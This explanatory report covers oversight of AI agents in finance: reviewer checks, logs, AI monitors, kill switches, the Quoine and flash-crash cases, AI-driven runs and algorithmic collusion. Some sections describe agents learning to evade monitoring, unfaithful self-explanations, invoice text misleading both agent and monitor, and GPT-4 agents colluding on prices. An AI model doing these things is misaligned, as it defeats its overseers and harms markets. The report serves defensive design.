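| Human on the loop | A person steps in periodically or when needed | The duty manager gets an alert if a deposit rate looks odd |
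| AI in the loop | AI helps people monitor, and they respond | A second model scans payments and alerts a clerk |
| Human in command | People decide how much autonomy to allow and set the guardrails | The treasurer signs a 90-day mandate |
| Contestability | People affected can appeal | A refused applicant asks the lender to look again |

The draft's list also includes the kill switch. A firm can combine these forms, and the Board suggests setting conditions for moving from one to another. For example, the treasury agent might have a human on the loop when it places deposits, and switch to a human in the loop if it makes two mistakes in a week.

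Letting applicants contest the lending model's decisions is useful because they often know what went wrong. Someone who typed two extra zeros into the income field can spot the mistake in seconds if the lender shows them the figure it used. The lender also pays for a review only when someone appeals. But appeals cannot be the only check, because an applicant who gets a loan because of a mistake has little reason to complain, and others will give up without appealing.

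Whatever form oversight takes, the Board considers it meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Incentive is easy to overlook. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on how many payments she clears in an hour loses money each time she stops to phone a supplier. The draft recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. It also recommends that staff who did not design a system monitor it after release, and that the firm record who is responsible at each stage and train them for it. A firm that buys its system should find out whether the vendor designed it for human oversight.

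### Checking for rubber stamps

The draft advises firms to analyse how their reviewers behave. Firms should investigate when a reviewer consistently approves an agent's recommendations without changes, which the Board calls rubber-stamping. They should also investigate overrides that suggest the agent is pursuing the wrong aims.

A high approval rate is, by itself, weak evidence of how carefully a reviewer checks payments. If one payment in 100 is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors approves 99.4%, and one who never reads anything approves 100%. The reviewer who catches 60% would have to check about 500 payments before the chance of rejecting none fell below 5%. If only one payment in 10,000 is wrong, that number rises to about 50,000.

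The time spent on each request is better evidence of whether the reviewer checked it. A reviewer who takes four seconds to approve a payment to a changed account has not phoned anyone to confirm the change. But a slow reviewer may just have left the window open, and some staff will do this deliberately once they learn that the firm measures time.

The most direct test is to plant false payments among the real requests and count how many the reviewers stop. The measured rate can then replace the guess of 60% in the trigger formula, though a small test leaves a wide margin of error. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 false payments, the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, it is probably between 50% and 70%. The test should include some kinds of false payment that staff have not seen before, because using only familiar tricks will overstate how many they catch. The payment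 software must also block every planted payment from leaving the firm, since a reviewer who misses one will approve it.

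## Monitoring, stopping and reversing a running system

A reviewer sees only the actions that trigger an approval request. The treasury agent takes most of its steps without one, so the firm needs a record of those steps, a way to stop the agent, and a plan for paying the bills that fall due while it is off.

### What to record

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board suggests that firms record how an agent works as well as what it produces. The record would cover the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the data and tools it used, the outcome, and what the agent treated as success. The log for an invented payment might look like this:

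| Entry | Logged | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pay invoice 4417 | The mandate |
| Data read | Invoice, supplier record, staff payroll file | The files this kind of task needs |
| Reason given | "Invoice matches the purchase order" | The purchase order |
| Outcome | $18,000 sent at 10:42 | The bank's statement |
| Agent's account of success | "Paid on time" | The due date |

The Board treats access beyond the task, such as reading more customer records than a job needs, as a possible sign of scope creep or misuse. Simple software can detect this by comparing the files the agent read with a list of the files the task needs, and flagging any that are not on the list, such as a payroll file. The agent may have had a harmless reason for opening the file, such as looking for a contact name, but the warning can arrive before any money has moved.

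Separate software should write the log, because an agent that writes its own log could leave things out. The firm also needs an outside record to check the log against. RTS 6, the European Commission's standards for algorithmic trading, requires firms to reconcile their trading logs with the records of trading venues and brokers, in real time if those parties supply the data in real time. A payment firm can check its log against its bank statement.

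Some firms may prefer not to monitor their systems closely. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that thorough monitoring produces evidence against a firm, which can plead ignorance if it monitors little. That plea should be weak in Britain, where a senior manager has to show that they took reasonable steps. The incentive to monitor less may be stronger in the EU. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a lender will have to suspend its credit model if it has reason to think the model presents a risk, and close monitoring makes it more likely to find such a reason.

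### Why the agent's explanation is not proof

When a language model explains an action, it produces words that plausibly follow the preceding text, as it does when writing anything else. The explanation need not match the computation that led to the action, and Reed and colleagues warn that it has no necessary connection with the truth.

Staff can test an agent's stated reason for a decision by changing the fact it cites and rerunning the case. Suppose the agent places $5 million with Bank A and gives A's better credit rating as the reason. Staff swap the ratings of Bank A and Bank B and rerun the case 20 times on a copy of the system. If the agent still picks A in 19 of the runs, the rating was probably not what mattered. If it switches to B when staff list B first, it was probably picking the first name on the list. This method works only for reasons that somebody thinks to test.

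The agent's account is still worth keeping so that it can be checked against other records. If the agent reports "paid on time" but the bank statement shows a payment after the due date, the agent either misread the date or used a different definition of "on time".

### Letting another AI watch

If each of the agent's 400 daily transactions takes ten steps, the log grows by 4,000 entries a day. A person spending 15 seconds on each entry would need nearly 17 hours to read them all. The Financial Stability Board accepts that monitoring may have to be continuous or done by AI, but the firm and the people in it remain accountable.

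A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. Suppose that 80 of every 100 mistakes the agent makes are slips, such as a wrong digit, and 20 are misreadings of its mandate, such as counting a deposit over the Easter weekend as one night. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misreadings, because it misreads the mandate in the same way.

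| | Mistakes | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Misreadings | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 26 |

A tester who plants only wrong digits will measure a catch rate of 90% but will not detect the misreadings, which are most of the errors the monitor misses.

The same text can also mislead both the agent and its monitor. If a fraudster hides a false approval in an invoice, a monitor that reads the invoice may accept it too. The firm can instead give the monitor the payment details, the bank statement and the supplier's history, and withhold the invoice text and the agent's explanation. Using another vendor's model as the monitor may help, though it was probably trained on much of the same text. A fixed rule that flags two identical payments in a week is far less capable than either model, but the wording of an invoice cannot stop it from flagging them.

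A trial outside finance gives some idea of how much a second agent can help. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, which lost money. Anthropic later tried again with newer models and better oversight tools, including a second agent that acted as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a games console. Because Anthropic changed the models and the oversight together, the results don't show how much the second agent contributed. The loss at the newspaper does show that good results with one group of customers may not carry over to another.

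Reed and colleagues add that training by trial and error may encourage agents to get around monitoring that interferes with their goal. A firm should therefore not reward an agent for triggering few alerts, since it might learn to avoid the alerts without correcting the underlying fault.

### From alert to action

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it while it trades. Real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event that triggers them. In that time, an algorithm that sends ten orders a second sends 50, while the treasury agent, limited to one payment a minute, sends at most one.

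The standards set no such deadline for people, who must respond "in a timely manner". An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and Knight Capital's warning emails went unread. The firm should therefore decide in advance what its software will do if nobody responds. For example, it might stop all payments after three minutes.

When someone does respond, they have several options. In the Financial Stability Board's draft, "kill switch" covers a range of mechanisms, from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation.

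| Response | What it means for the treasury agent | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | The payment software refuses all its requests | Money may be going astray, or nobody knows what is wrong | Bills go unpaid |
| Smaller limits | It may pay only established suppliers, up to $10,000 each | The fault is minor and staff know how far it extends | The fault may extend further than they think |
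| Handover | Staff prepare and release the payments | Payments cannot wait | It is slow, and staff may be out of practice |

Lowering the limit on each payment can still allow a large loss. A faulty agent that makes one $10,000 payment a minute can send out $600,000 in an hour, so the firm also has to lower the limit on the daily total.

To stop an agent fully, the payment software should withdraw account access from the agent and from any sub-agents and scheduled jobs, so that the stop does not depend on the agent following an instruction. Staff have to deal separately with payments already waiting in the bank's queue.

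Whether to stop the agent depends partly on the time of day. The agent saves about $750 an hour over an eight-hour day. Suppose it may have developed a fault that would send $500,000 to the wrong accounts in the next hour. At 10 a.m., with nothing urgent due, pausing it for an hour is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault exceeds 750/500,000, or about 1 in 670. At 3:30 p.m., half an hour before the bank's cut-off, the loan interest is still unpaid, so a pause would also cause the $200,000 default, and the chance would have to exceed about 40%. If a clerk can pay the interest by hand, the threshold is again about 1 in 670. A firm that has practised making a few critical payments without the agent can therefore justify stopping it on much weaker evidence.

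### When stopping does harm

Under RTS 6, a trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so it can stop one algorithm and leave the rest running. But cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. Suppose a firm buys $20 million of shares and plans to offset the risk by selling $20 million of futures, contracts whose price moves with the shares. If someone presses the kill switch after the firm has sold only $5 million of futures, it is left with $15 million of shares exposed to the market and loses $300,000 if the market falls 2%.

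RTS 6 requires firms to plan how they would manage outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. Firms must review and test these plans every year. This danger is greatest with market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell so that others can trade. When a large one withdraws, the remaining offers may be few and badly priced.

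Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that emergency controls will work well for agents. Someone must specify in advance what triggers a kill switch, which often won't be possible for agents in novel situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier state, but an irreversible action may leave no safe state to return to. They think the EU's AI Act doesn't account for this when it requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar control that halts them in a safe state.

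The argument about triggers is weaker if a firm bases them on consequences. A cap on total payments works regardless of what caused the payments, and a duty manager can stop the agent for a reason nobody listed in advance. But the argument still holds for harm that doesn't change any number being monitored. For example, when the agent locked up $10 million for 30 days, the firm's total cash stayed the same.

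Rolling back an agent's software does not bring back money it has already paid out. If staff restore a treasury agent to its 9 a.m. state, it will also have no record of the payments it made after that and may make them again. Staff therefore need to load the bank's own record before restarting it. If a payment cannot be reversed, the protection has to come before it is sent, through a limit, an approval or a delay.

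### A fallback that traded at 250 times the market rate

When a system cannot make a decision in the normal way, its fallback determines what it does. One of the best-documented fallback failures began with password changes at Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. The Singapore Court of Appeal describes it in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine was also the exchange's main market maker, and its technology chief estimated that it accounted for about 98% of market-making trades. On 13 April 2017 it changed several passwords but overlooked an update that its quoting program needed. The program could no longer collect prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The existing orders ran down over six days.

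B2C2, a trading firm, had a program that calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, expected that there might sometimes be too few orders to produce a starting price, so he gave the program a preset one to keep it running. For sales of ether, he first chose a very high number, then 50 bitcoin per ether, and finally 10. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

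Quoine's exchange also lent ether to some of its customers and used the prices of current orders to value their positions and check whether they could repay. With hardly any normal orders left on 19 April, the exchange's software flagged two customers as at risk of not repaying. It bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's preset price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day.

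Three automatic responses combined to produce those trades. Quoine's quoting program stopped and nobody fixed it, B2C2's program used its preset price, and the exchange bought at whatever price it found. Boonen knew that his program would offer ether at the preset price if the orders ran out, but he did not think anyone was likely to accept. However, the event that activated the preset price also removed the better offers that would have kept buyers away from it. A firm should therefore test each fallback in the conditions that would activate it. B2C2 was lucky that its preset price was not far too low, because it would then have sold its ether for much less than it was worth.

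The lending model could have a similar problem. Suppose ten applicants a day have no record at the credit bureau, and the model's fallback is to refer them to staff. At three minutes per application, this takes staff half an hour. If the bureau's connection fails for a whole day, the same fallback sends all 10,000 applications to staff, which would take them 500 hours. The lender needs a different fallback for a general failure, such as telling applicants to expect a decision the next day.

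### What the courts decided about reversal

B2C2 sued, and in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the judge held that Quoine had broken its contract because its terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine pointed to a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judge found that this was not part of the contract. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four appeal judges agreed that Quoine was liable. The appeal judges overturned a separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.

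The judge didn't order Quoine to return the bitcoin to B2C2. Bitcoin's price had risen so much by the time of the trial decision that he thought returning it would cause Quoine substantial hardship, and he left damages for a later stage. A dispute over a reversal can therefore last so long that it is no longer practical to put things back as they were.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the buyers had mistakenly believed they were paying close to the market price. Such a mistake can undo a contract only if it concerns a term of the contract and the other side knew of it, though a looser version of the rule also applies if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. According to Asia Law Network, the majority saw the buyers' belief as a mistaken assumption about how the platform worked, which did not meet the test.

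Knowledge was hard to establish because no person at either firm knew about the trades as they happened. The courts looked instead at what Boonen, the programmer, had known. The trial judge considered his state of mind when he wrote the software. The appeal court extended the period up to the moment of the trade, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* notes. The appeal court asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found Boonen's design opportunistic but not sinister, since its main purpose was to keep the program running, and the appeal failed.

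The Singapore Court of Appeal said it would be wrong to ignore what a programmer, or the person running the algorithm, learned after the algorithm was written. If staff read an alert about a counterparty's mistake and leave the system on to profit from it, their firm may lose trades that a firm with no such alert could keep.

The judges tied their reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The programmer's intentions are a fair guide to what such a program will do, but a poor guide to what a language-model agent will do. The vendor trained the model, the firm's staff wrote the mandate, and the agent chose the price, so it is unclear whose knowledge should count. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this problem for systems that run with no human in the loop. The appeal court's mention of the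 person running the algorithm may let later judges focus on the firm's staff, but nobody should rely on that.

Agreeing beforehand on when trades can be reversed would be safer. A contract could let either side cancel, within an hour, any trade priced more than 20% away from the average on three other exchanges. Quoine had a similar idea, but the courts found no such term in its contract with B2C2.

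### A drill for the treasury agent

The payment firm can rehearse a stop on a quiet day. Testers give the agent yesterday's invoices with new numbers, so a check for repeated numbers will not catch them.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent starts paying yesterday's bills again. The payment software diverts the money to a dummy account. |
| 10:02 | A monitoring program finds three payments with the same payees and amounts as yesterday's. It alerts the duty manager and her deputy. |
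| 10:04 | The duty manager reads the alert. If nobody had answered by 10:05, the software would have stopped all payments itself. |
| 10:05 | She presses the kill switch, and the payment software withdraws the agent's access before it can make a sixth payment. |
| 10:08 | A clerk asks the bank which queued payments it could still cancel and how to recall the rest. |
| 10:15 | Another clerk opens a list of today's bills that does not depend on the agent and pays the loan interest by hand. |
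| 10:30 | The treasurer chooses a handover. With 300 payments left at three minutes each, three clerks will finish at 3:30 p.m. |
| 11:00 | Staff save the logs and match every payment since the previous evening against the bank's record. |

Five payments got through. With a cap of $250,000 each, they would total at most $1.25 million, half the maximum loss calculated earlier for a ten-minute response. The firm can now use a measured response time in that calculation instead of a guess.

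The firm should vary the time of the drill and who is available for it. It could repeat the drill at 3:40 p.m., when stopping is most expensive, and with the duty manager unreachable. RTS 6 requires trading firms to test their out-of-hours contact procedures, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. A payment firm whose agent works at night needs the same test.

### Giving the authority back

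After a real stop, the firm loses $6,000 in savings for each day the agent is off, so managers will want to restart it quickly. They should set the conditions for a restart in advance.

Staff should first try to reproduce the fault on a copy of the system. This may take many attempts, because an agent may respond differently to the same case. If it fails once in 50 tries on average, there is still a 13% chance that 100 reruns will show no failure. Reed and colleagues warn that a single breach gives little insight into whether the system will act that way again, and that methods for correcting autonomous AI are still at the research stage. A repair outside the model is easier to verify. After the duplicate payments, for example, the firm could have its payment software hold any payment that matches a recent one in payee and amount. A new line in the prompt might also work, but staff would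 have to repeat the scenario tests to find out.

Before the agent restarts, the firm's accounts also have to match the bank's, and the agent has to start from the corrected accounts. Someone who does not depend on the savings the agent produces should sign off on the restart.

The agent can then regain its authority in stages. For the first week, it might only prepare payments for staff to release. For the next two weeks, it could pay established suppliers up to $10,000 each and $100,000 a day in total. It would go back a stage after any payment that staff cannot explain. The Financial Stability Board's draft similarly mentions limiting a system to lower-risk areas until concerns ease, often as a temporary measure. If staff have not found the cause of the problem, the lower limits should stay, however much time has passed. If the agent no longer saves enough under those limits to justify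 the risk, the firm should retire it.

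## When other firms' algorithms meet the same surprise

A firm's limits and kill switches control only its own systems, so they do little about the combined effect when many firms' systems react to the same news.

Suppose 200 payment firms each run a treasury agent under the repaired mandate, and each has $5 million on overnight deposit at the same bank. One morning a news agency reports that the bank has made large losses. Every mandate ranks available cash above interest, so no agent renews its deposit. None of the agents breaks a limit or needs approval, and any treasurer would call the decision sensible. But the bank loses $1 billion of funding that morning and may have to sell assets at a loss to replace it, even if the report was false.

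Lending models can have a similar effect on a town. If every lender's model marks down applicants from the town where the large employer is closing, local shops lose customers who can no longer borrow. Some of the shops then close, and the defaults that the models predicted come true.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5% or 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, traced the sequence of events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

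At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

The program's target of 9% of trading volume makes sense only if high volume means plenty of willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts, but at about 2:41 they began to sell them, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster. If resales raise volume from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales rise from 900 to 4,500 a minute, although no new buyer has arrived. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency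 traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds to prevent a further steep fall. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The program finished at about 2:51, having sold everything in roughly 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using human traders and programs that considered price and time.

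Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had recovered. Firms that normally quote share prices had software that paused when prices moved abruptly, which was a sensible precaution. But so many paused at once that the only quotes left for some orders were placeholders, as low as a cent or as high as $100,000. Like B2C2's preset price, these were quotes that nobody had expected anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and were later cancelled.

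### The dispute over the selling program

CME Group, which owns the exchange, replied that the company's orders made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume and less than 9% while the program ran. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This makes it harder to blame the crash on a sudden change in their behaviour, though a pattern that is harmless on a quiet day may still do harm during heavy selling.

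The 2010 report also did not mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large E-mini orders that day, intending to cancel them, to make other traders think that many people wanted to sell. American authorities charged him in 2015, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. The CFTC alleged that his orders contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers, but not that they alone caused the crash.

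How much the program contributed to the fall in prices is therefore uncertain. CME Group's percentages don't resolve this, because much of the other volume came from traders buying contracts from one another and reselling them seconds later, which is different from an order to sell $4.1 billion. Whatever the main cause, it would have been a sensible precaution to set the program to pause if the price fell too far.

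### Why expecting a sale is a reason to sell

Suppose ten funds hold equal amounts of the same bond, and each fund's sale lowers the price by 1% of its original level. The first fund to sell gets about the full original price, and the last gets 91% of it. A fund that expects the others to hold can hold too and collect the interest, but if it expects them to sell, it should sell before they do, even if it thinks the bond is sound. A fast system can make that sale before a person has read the news.

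Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, put this kind of choice into a mathematical model. Each investor either runs, by selling or withdrawing money, or stays. Let θ be the share of investors whose withdrawal would cause a crisis. Staying costs c and earns b if there is no crisis, while a successful run earns zero. A share µ of investors use AI and always get out if they try. The rest are people, who get out with probability p. If everyone tries to run, the share that gets out is

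k = (1 − µ)p + µ

The investor who is undecided between running and staying treats every possible share of others trying to run as equally likely. In her view, the chance of avoiding a crisis is therefore θ/k. Staying is worth b × θ/k − c on average, which is zero when

θ* = (c/b) × k

A crisis occurs if the system's resilience, θ, is below this threshold. With invented values of c/b = 0.4 and p = 0.5, the threshold rises with the share of AI investors:

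| Share of investors using AI | Crisis if resilience is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| A quarter | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.30 |
| All | 0.40 |

A system with a resilience of 0.27 is safe when only people invest in it, but goes into crisis when half the investors use AI.

AI can also make a run more sudden. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI gives investors more precise information about θ. The threshold stays the same, but fewer investors misjudge whether θ is above or below it. As a result, fewer investors withdraw needlessly when θ is above the threshold, and nearly all of them run when it is below. If investors rely heavily on the same public information, the model can have more than one stable outcome, so the same facts may lead to calm or to a run, depending on what investors expect each other to do.

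### Which assumptions matter most

AI raises the threshold in this formula only because more attempts to withdraw succeed. A person who fails to withdraw on Monday may try again on Tuesday. If nearly everyone manages to withdraw within the week and the bank can't find new funding in that time, p is already close to 1, and AI makes the crisis faster but hardly more likely. How much AI raises the likelihood of a crisis therefore depends on whether slow withdrawals give anyone time to help the bank.

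The formula also leaves out the advantage of selling first, since a successful run earns zero whether it is the first or the last. Danielsson and Uthemann argue in words that this advantage exists, and adding it to the formula would probably make the model more fragile. Investors in the model also cannot buy, though buyers ended the fall in the E-mini in 2010.

AI could make the system safer if it lowered the cost of staying, for example through better hedging. If c/b were 0.2 for AI investors and 0.4 for people, the lower cost would exactly cancel the effect of speed in the table. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to absorb small shocks and amplify severe ones, which would make ordinary days calmer and crises worse. That is plausible, but the model covers only a single decision and does not represent ordinary days.

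They also treat AI as a rational maximiser, but not all AI systems behave like one. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. Investors run by Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error, all withdrew even when the fund's investments were strong. Those run by language models never withdrew then, but were unpredictable when the investments were middling.

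Anand and colleagues attribute the needless withdrawals to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner stops choosing an option after a bad experience and so never finds out that the experience was unusual. An algorithm that stayed in the fund while others were withdrawing may have learned never to stay. Someone who knew only that all these systems were "AI" could not have predicted which ones would withdraw.

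### Trust from calm times

Firms keep giving AI more important tasks, which reminds Danielsson and Uthemann of the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. Firms come to trust a system because it performs well in ordinary conditions, but that record is least relevant in a crisis, when the most important decisions are made.

They argue that more data won't fix this. Each crisis unfolds differently, and its course depends on how governments and central banks respond. Officials often keep their intentions vague, change jobs, and don't know what they will do until they see the circumstances, so no dataset contains their response for a model to learn.

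A model that underestimates risk can also lead clients to take more of it. Brokers require a deposit, called margin, from clients who hold risky positions. If a model trained on quiet years sets margin at 5% instead of 10%, a client with $1 million can hold $20 million of positions instead of $10 million, and a 5% fall in price wipes out the whole deposit.

This argument conflicts with their assumption that AI has better information, at least in an unprecedented crisis. They note evidence that AI can improve crisis prediction, but doubt that this extends to unprecedented crises. The result about speed holds either way, because the threshold does not depend on how precise the information is.

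### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Algorithms can also harm a market without causing a crash, by learning to keep prices favourable to themselves. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several Q-learning traders have private information about an asset's value. If the traders competed hard, their orders would quickly push the price to that value and shrink their profits. Without any agreement or communication, they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition.

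When few random orders disturb the price, an unusual price is a sign that one of the algorithms has started trading more aggressively. The others respond by trading aggressively for a while, which cuts everyone's profits, so each learns to trade cautiously. When random orders hide what the others are doing, the algorithms can't detect and punish aggressive trading this way, but a learning error leads to similar caution. After an aggressive order loses money by bad luck, an algorithm avoids such orders and never places enough of them to correct its estimate of how profitable they are. This resembles the hot stove effect in the mutual fund simulation.

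Language models can reach high prices with much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents soon set prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the prompt's wording substantially changed how far above that level the prices were.

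These simulations have few competitors and stable rules, while real markets have new entrants, changing conditions and customers who bargain. Q-learning can also need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy. At one decision a day, 500,000 rounds would take 2,000 years of trading, but at one a second they would take about 21 trading days, so slow learning is a weak objection in fast markets. Traders would also probably train their algorithms on simulated or past data before using them.

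Some evidence comes from a real market outside finance. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices, and could not observe what the software had learned.

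In November 2026, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, listed collusion among the dangers of autonomous trading agents (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Such collusion is hard to prosecute because competition law usually requires evidence of an agreement, and these algorithms never make one.

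### The Bank of England's tests and judgement

In April 2026 Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England's tests would focus on herding, in which many traders do the same thing and deepen a sell-off. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

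The main experiment is a simulated market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers. The Bank runs it with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. *Project Logos* (2026), a BIS project summary, listed the work as ongoing in June and described the researchers' plans to compare the agents with simpler rule-based ones, look for what makes them act alike, put them under stress and try out interventions. Breeden said the work could also explore whether agents' goals should include public policy objectives.

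The partners have announced aims but no findings, so the project cannot yet show how likely herding is. Even if it finds that language models do not herd, other kinds of learning algorithm might. When investments were strong in the mutual fund simulation, the language models kept their money in, while the Q-learning investors withdrew theirs.

The FPC's view of present risk has changed less than its view of future risk. In March, it expected risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deployed more advanced AI (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that trading firms mainly used more autonomous AI for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. It added that firms may rely on AI more directly for trading if it starts to outperform older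 models in tests.

In its latest assessment, published on 26 November, the FPC still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited but wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It also warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each works as intended, much like the 200 treasury agents. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

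### When variety helps

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* accepts that AI could make markets more efficient. Danielsson and Uthemann cite research finding that algorithmic trading generally makes it easier to buy and sell in normal conditions, though high-frequency traders struggle when many assets suffer shocks together. If AI spots a false rumour sooner, its users can buy from panicking sellers.

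Firms that use different models are less likely to all sell at once, because their models make different mistakes. Suppose ten firms each use a model that has a 10% chance of selling on a false alarm. If the mistakes are independent, five or more firms sell together in only about one of every 600 false alarms. If all ten use the same model and it gives every firm the same answer, they all sell together in one of every ten. The average number of sellers per false alarm is one in both cases, and each firm's tests show the same 10% error rate, so no firm can detect the danger from its own results.

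Real models fall somewhere in between. Firms buy data from the same few vendors, copy methods that work, and must meet the same regulations, so separately built models may still agree too often. Variety among models also does not help if the news is true and everyone has good reason to leave.

### What one firm can do

A firm can check whether a second supplier's model makes different mistakes from the first by running both on the same 100 invented false alarms. If each model sells in 20 of them and their mistakes are independent, both should sell in about four of the same false alarms. If both sell in 18 of the same ones, the second model adds little variety, perhaps because both suppliers use the same underlying model.

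Pre-release tests usually assume that other firms behave normally, so the firm should add some in which other firms sell at the same time. Suppose a firm holds $20 million of a bond, and buyers normally take $50 million of it a day. If the firm sells alone, it can sell everything in a day. If nine similar firms sell too, the total is $200 million and the last seller waits four days, or longer if buyers withdraw. The firm should plan to pay its bills during those days without the money from the bond.

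Cash is the most dependable protection, because a firm that doesn't need to sell can wait. A trading firm can also run its agent against copies of that agent and check whether their combined profits rise above the competitive level. If they do, the firm should change the agent's goal or training before release.

If only one firm makes its agent wait ten minutes before selling, it protects the market slightly but gets a worse price than the firms that don't wait. A firm won't discover this problem by answering the six questions about delegation, because they are about a single firm's task.

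### What only exchanges and authorities can do

An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 9% at its worst, but market-wide halts in American shares started only at a 10% fall. Within weeks, regulators introduced pauses for individual shares. Market-wide halts now start when the S&P 500 falls 7%, and they stopped trading four times in March 2020.

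A pause can also encourage people to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rules closed the market on two of their first four trading days, and regulators then suspended them. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before the next halt. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that AI systems will anticipate halts more skilfully and trade around them through other markets. Adrian (2026) adds that halts and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets, where no single exchange can halt all trading. Breeden has raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

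Central banks can change what investors expect. Danielsson and Uthemann propose emergency lending or support that starts automatically, because officials may be too slow to stop an algorithm-driven run. If a central bank is known to step in after a 10% fall, a strategy that pays off only after a 20% fall becomes less attractive. But firms sure of rescue may hold less cash, so central banks would need to charge enough for the support to discourage firms from relying on it.

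Authorities can also collect information that no single firm has. None of the 200 treasurers knows that 199 others use a similar agent and the same bank. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest a register of the AI systems that firms use for critical functions, and direct links through which a regulator's AI could query firms' systems on how they would respond to a shock. The regulator would add up the responses, send the result back to the systems and repeat the query until the responses stopped changing. This would be faster than asking people, but an agent's response to a hypothetical shock may differ from what it does with real money.

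Britain also has a regime for supervising suppliers that are critical to the financial system. In April 2026 the government expected to choose the first suppliers to supervise that year, according to CNA. The regime could make it less likely that an AI provider's failure stops many banks at once. It would do less about herding, because banks that use the same model could all sell at once even if the model never goes offline.
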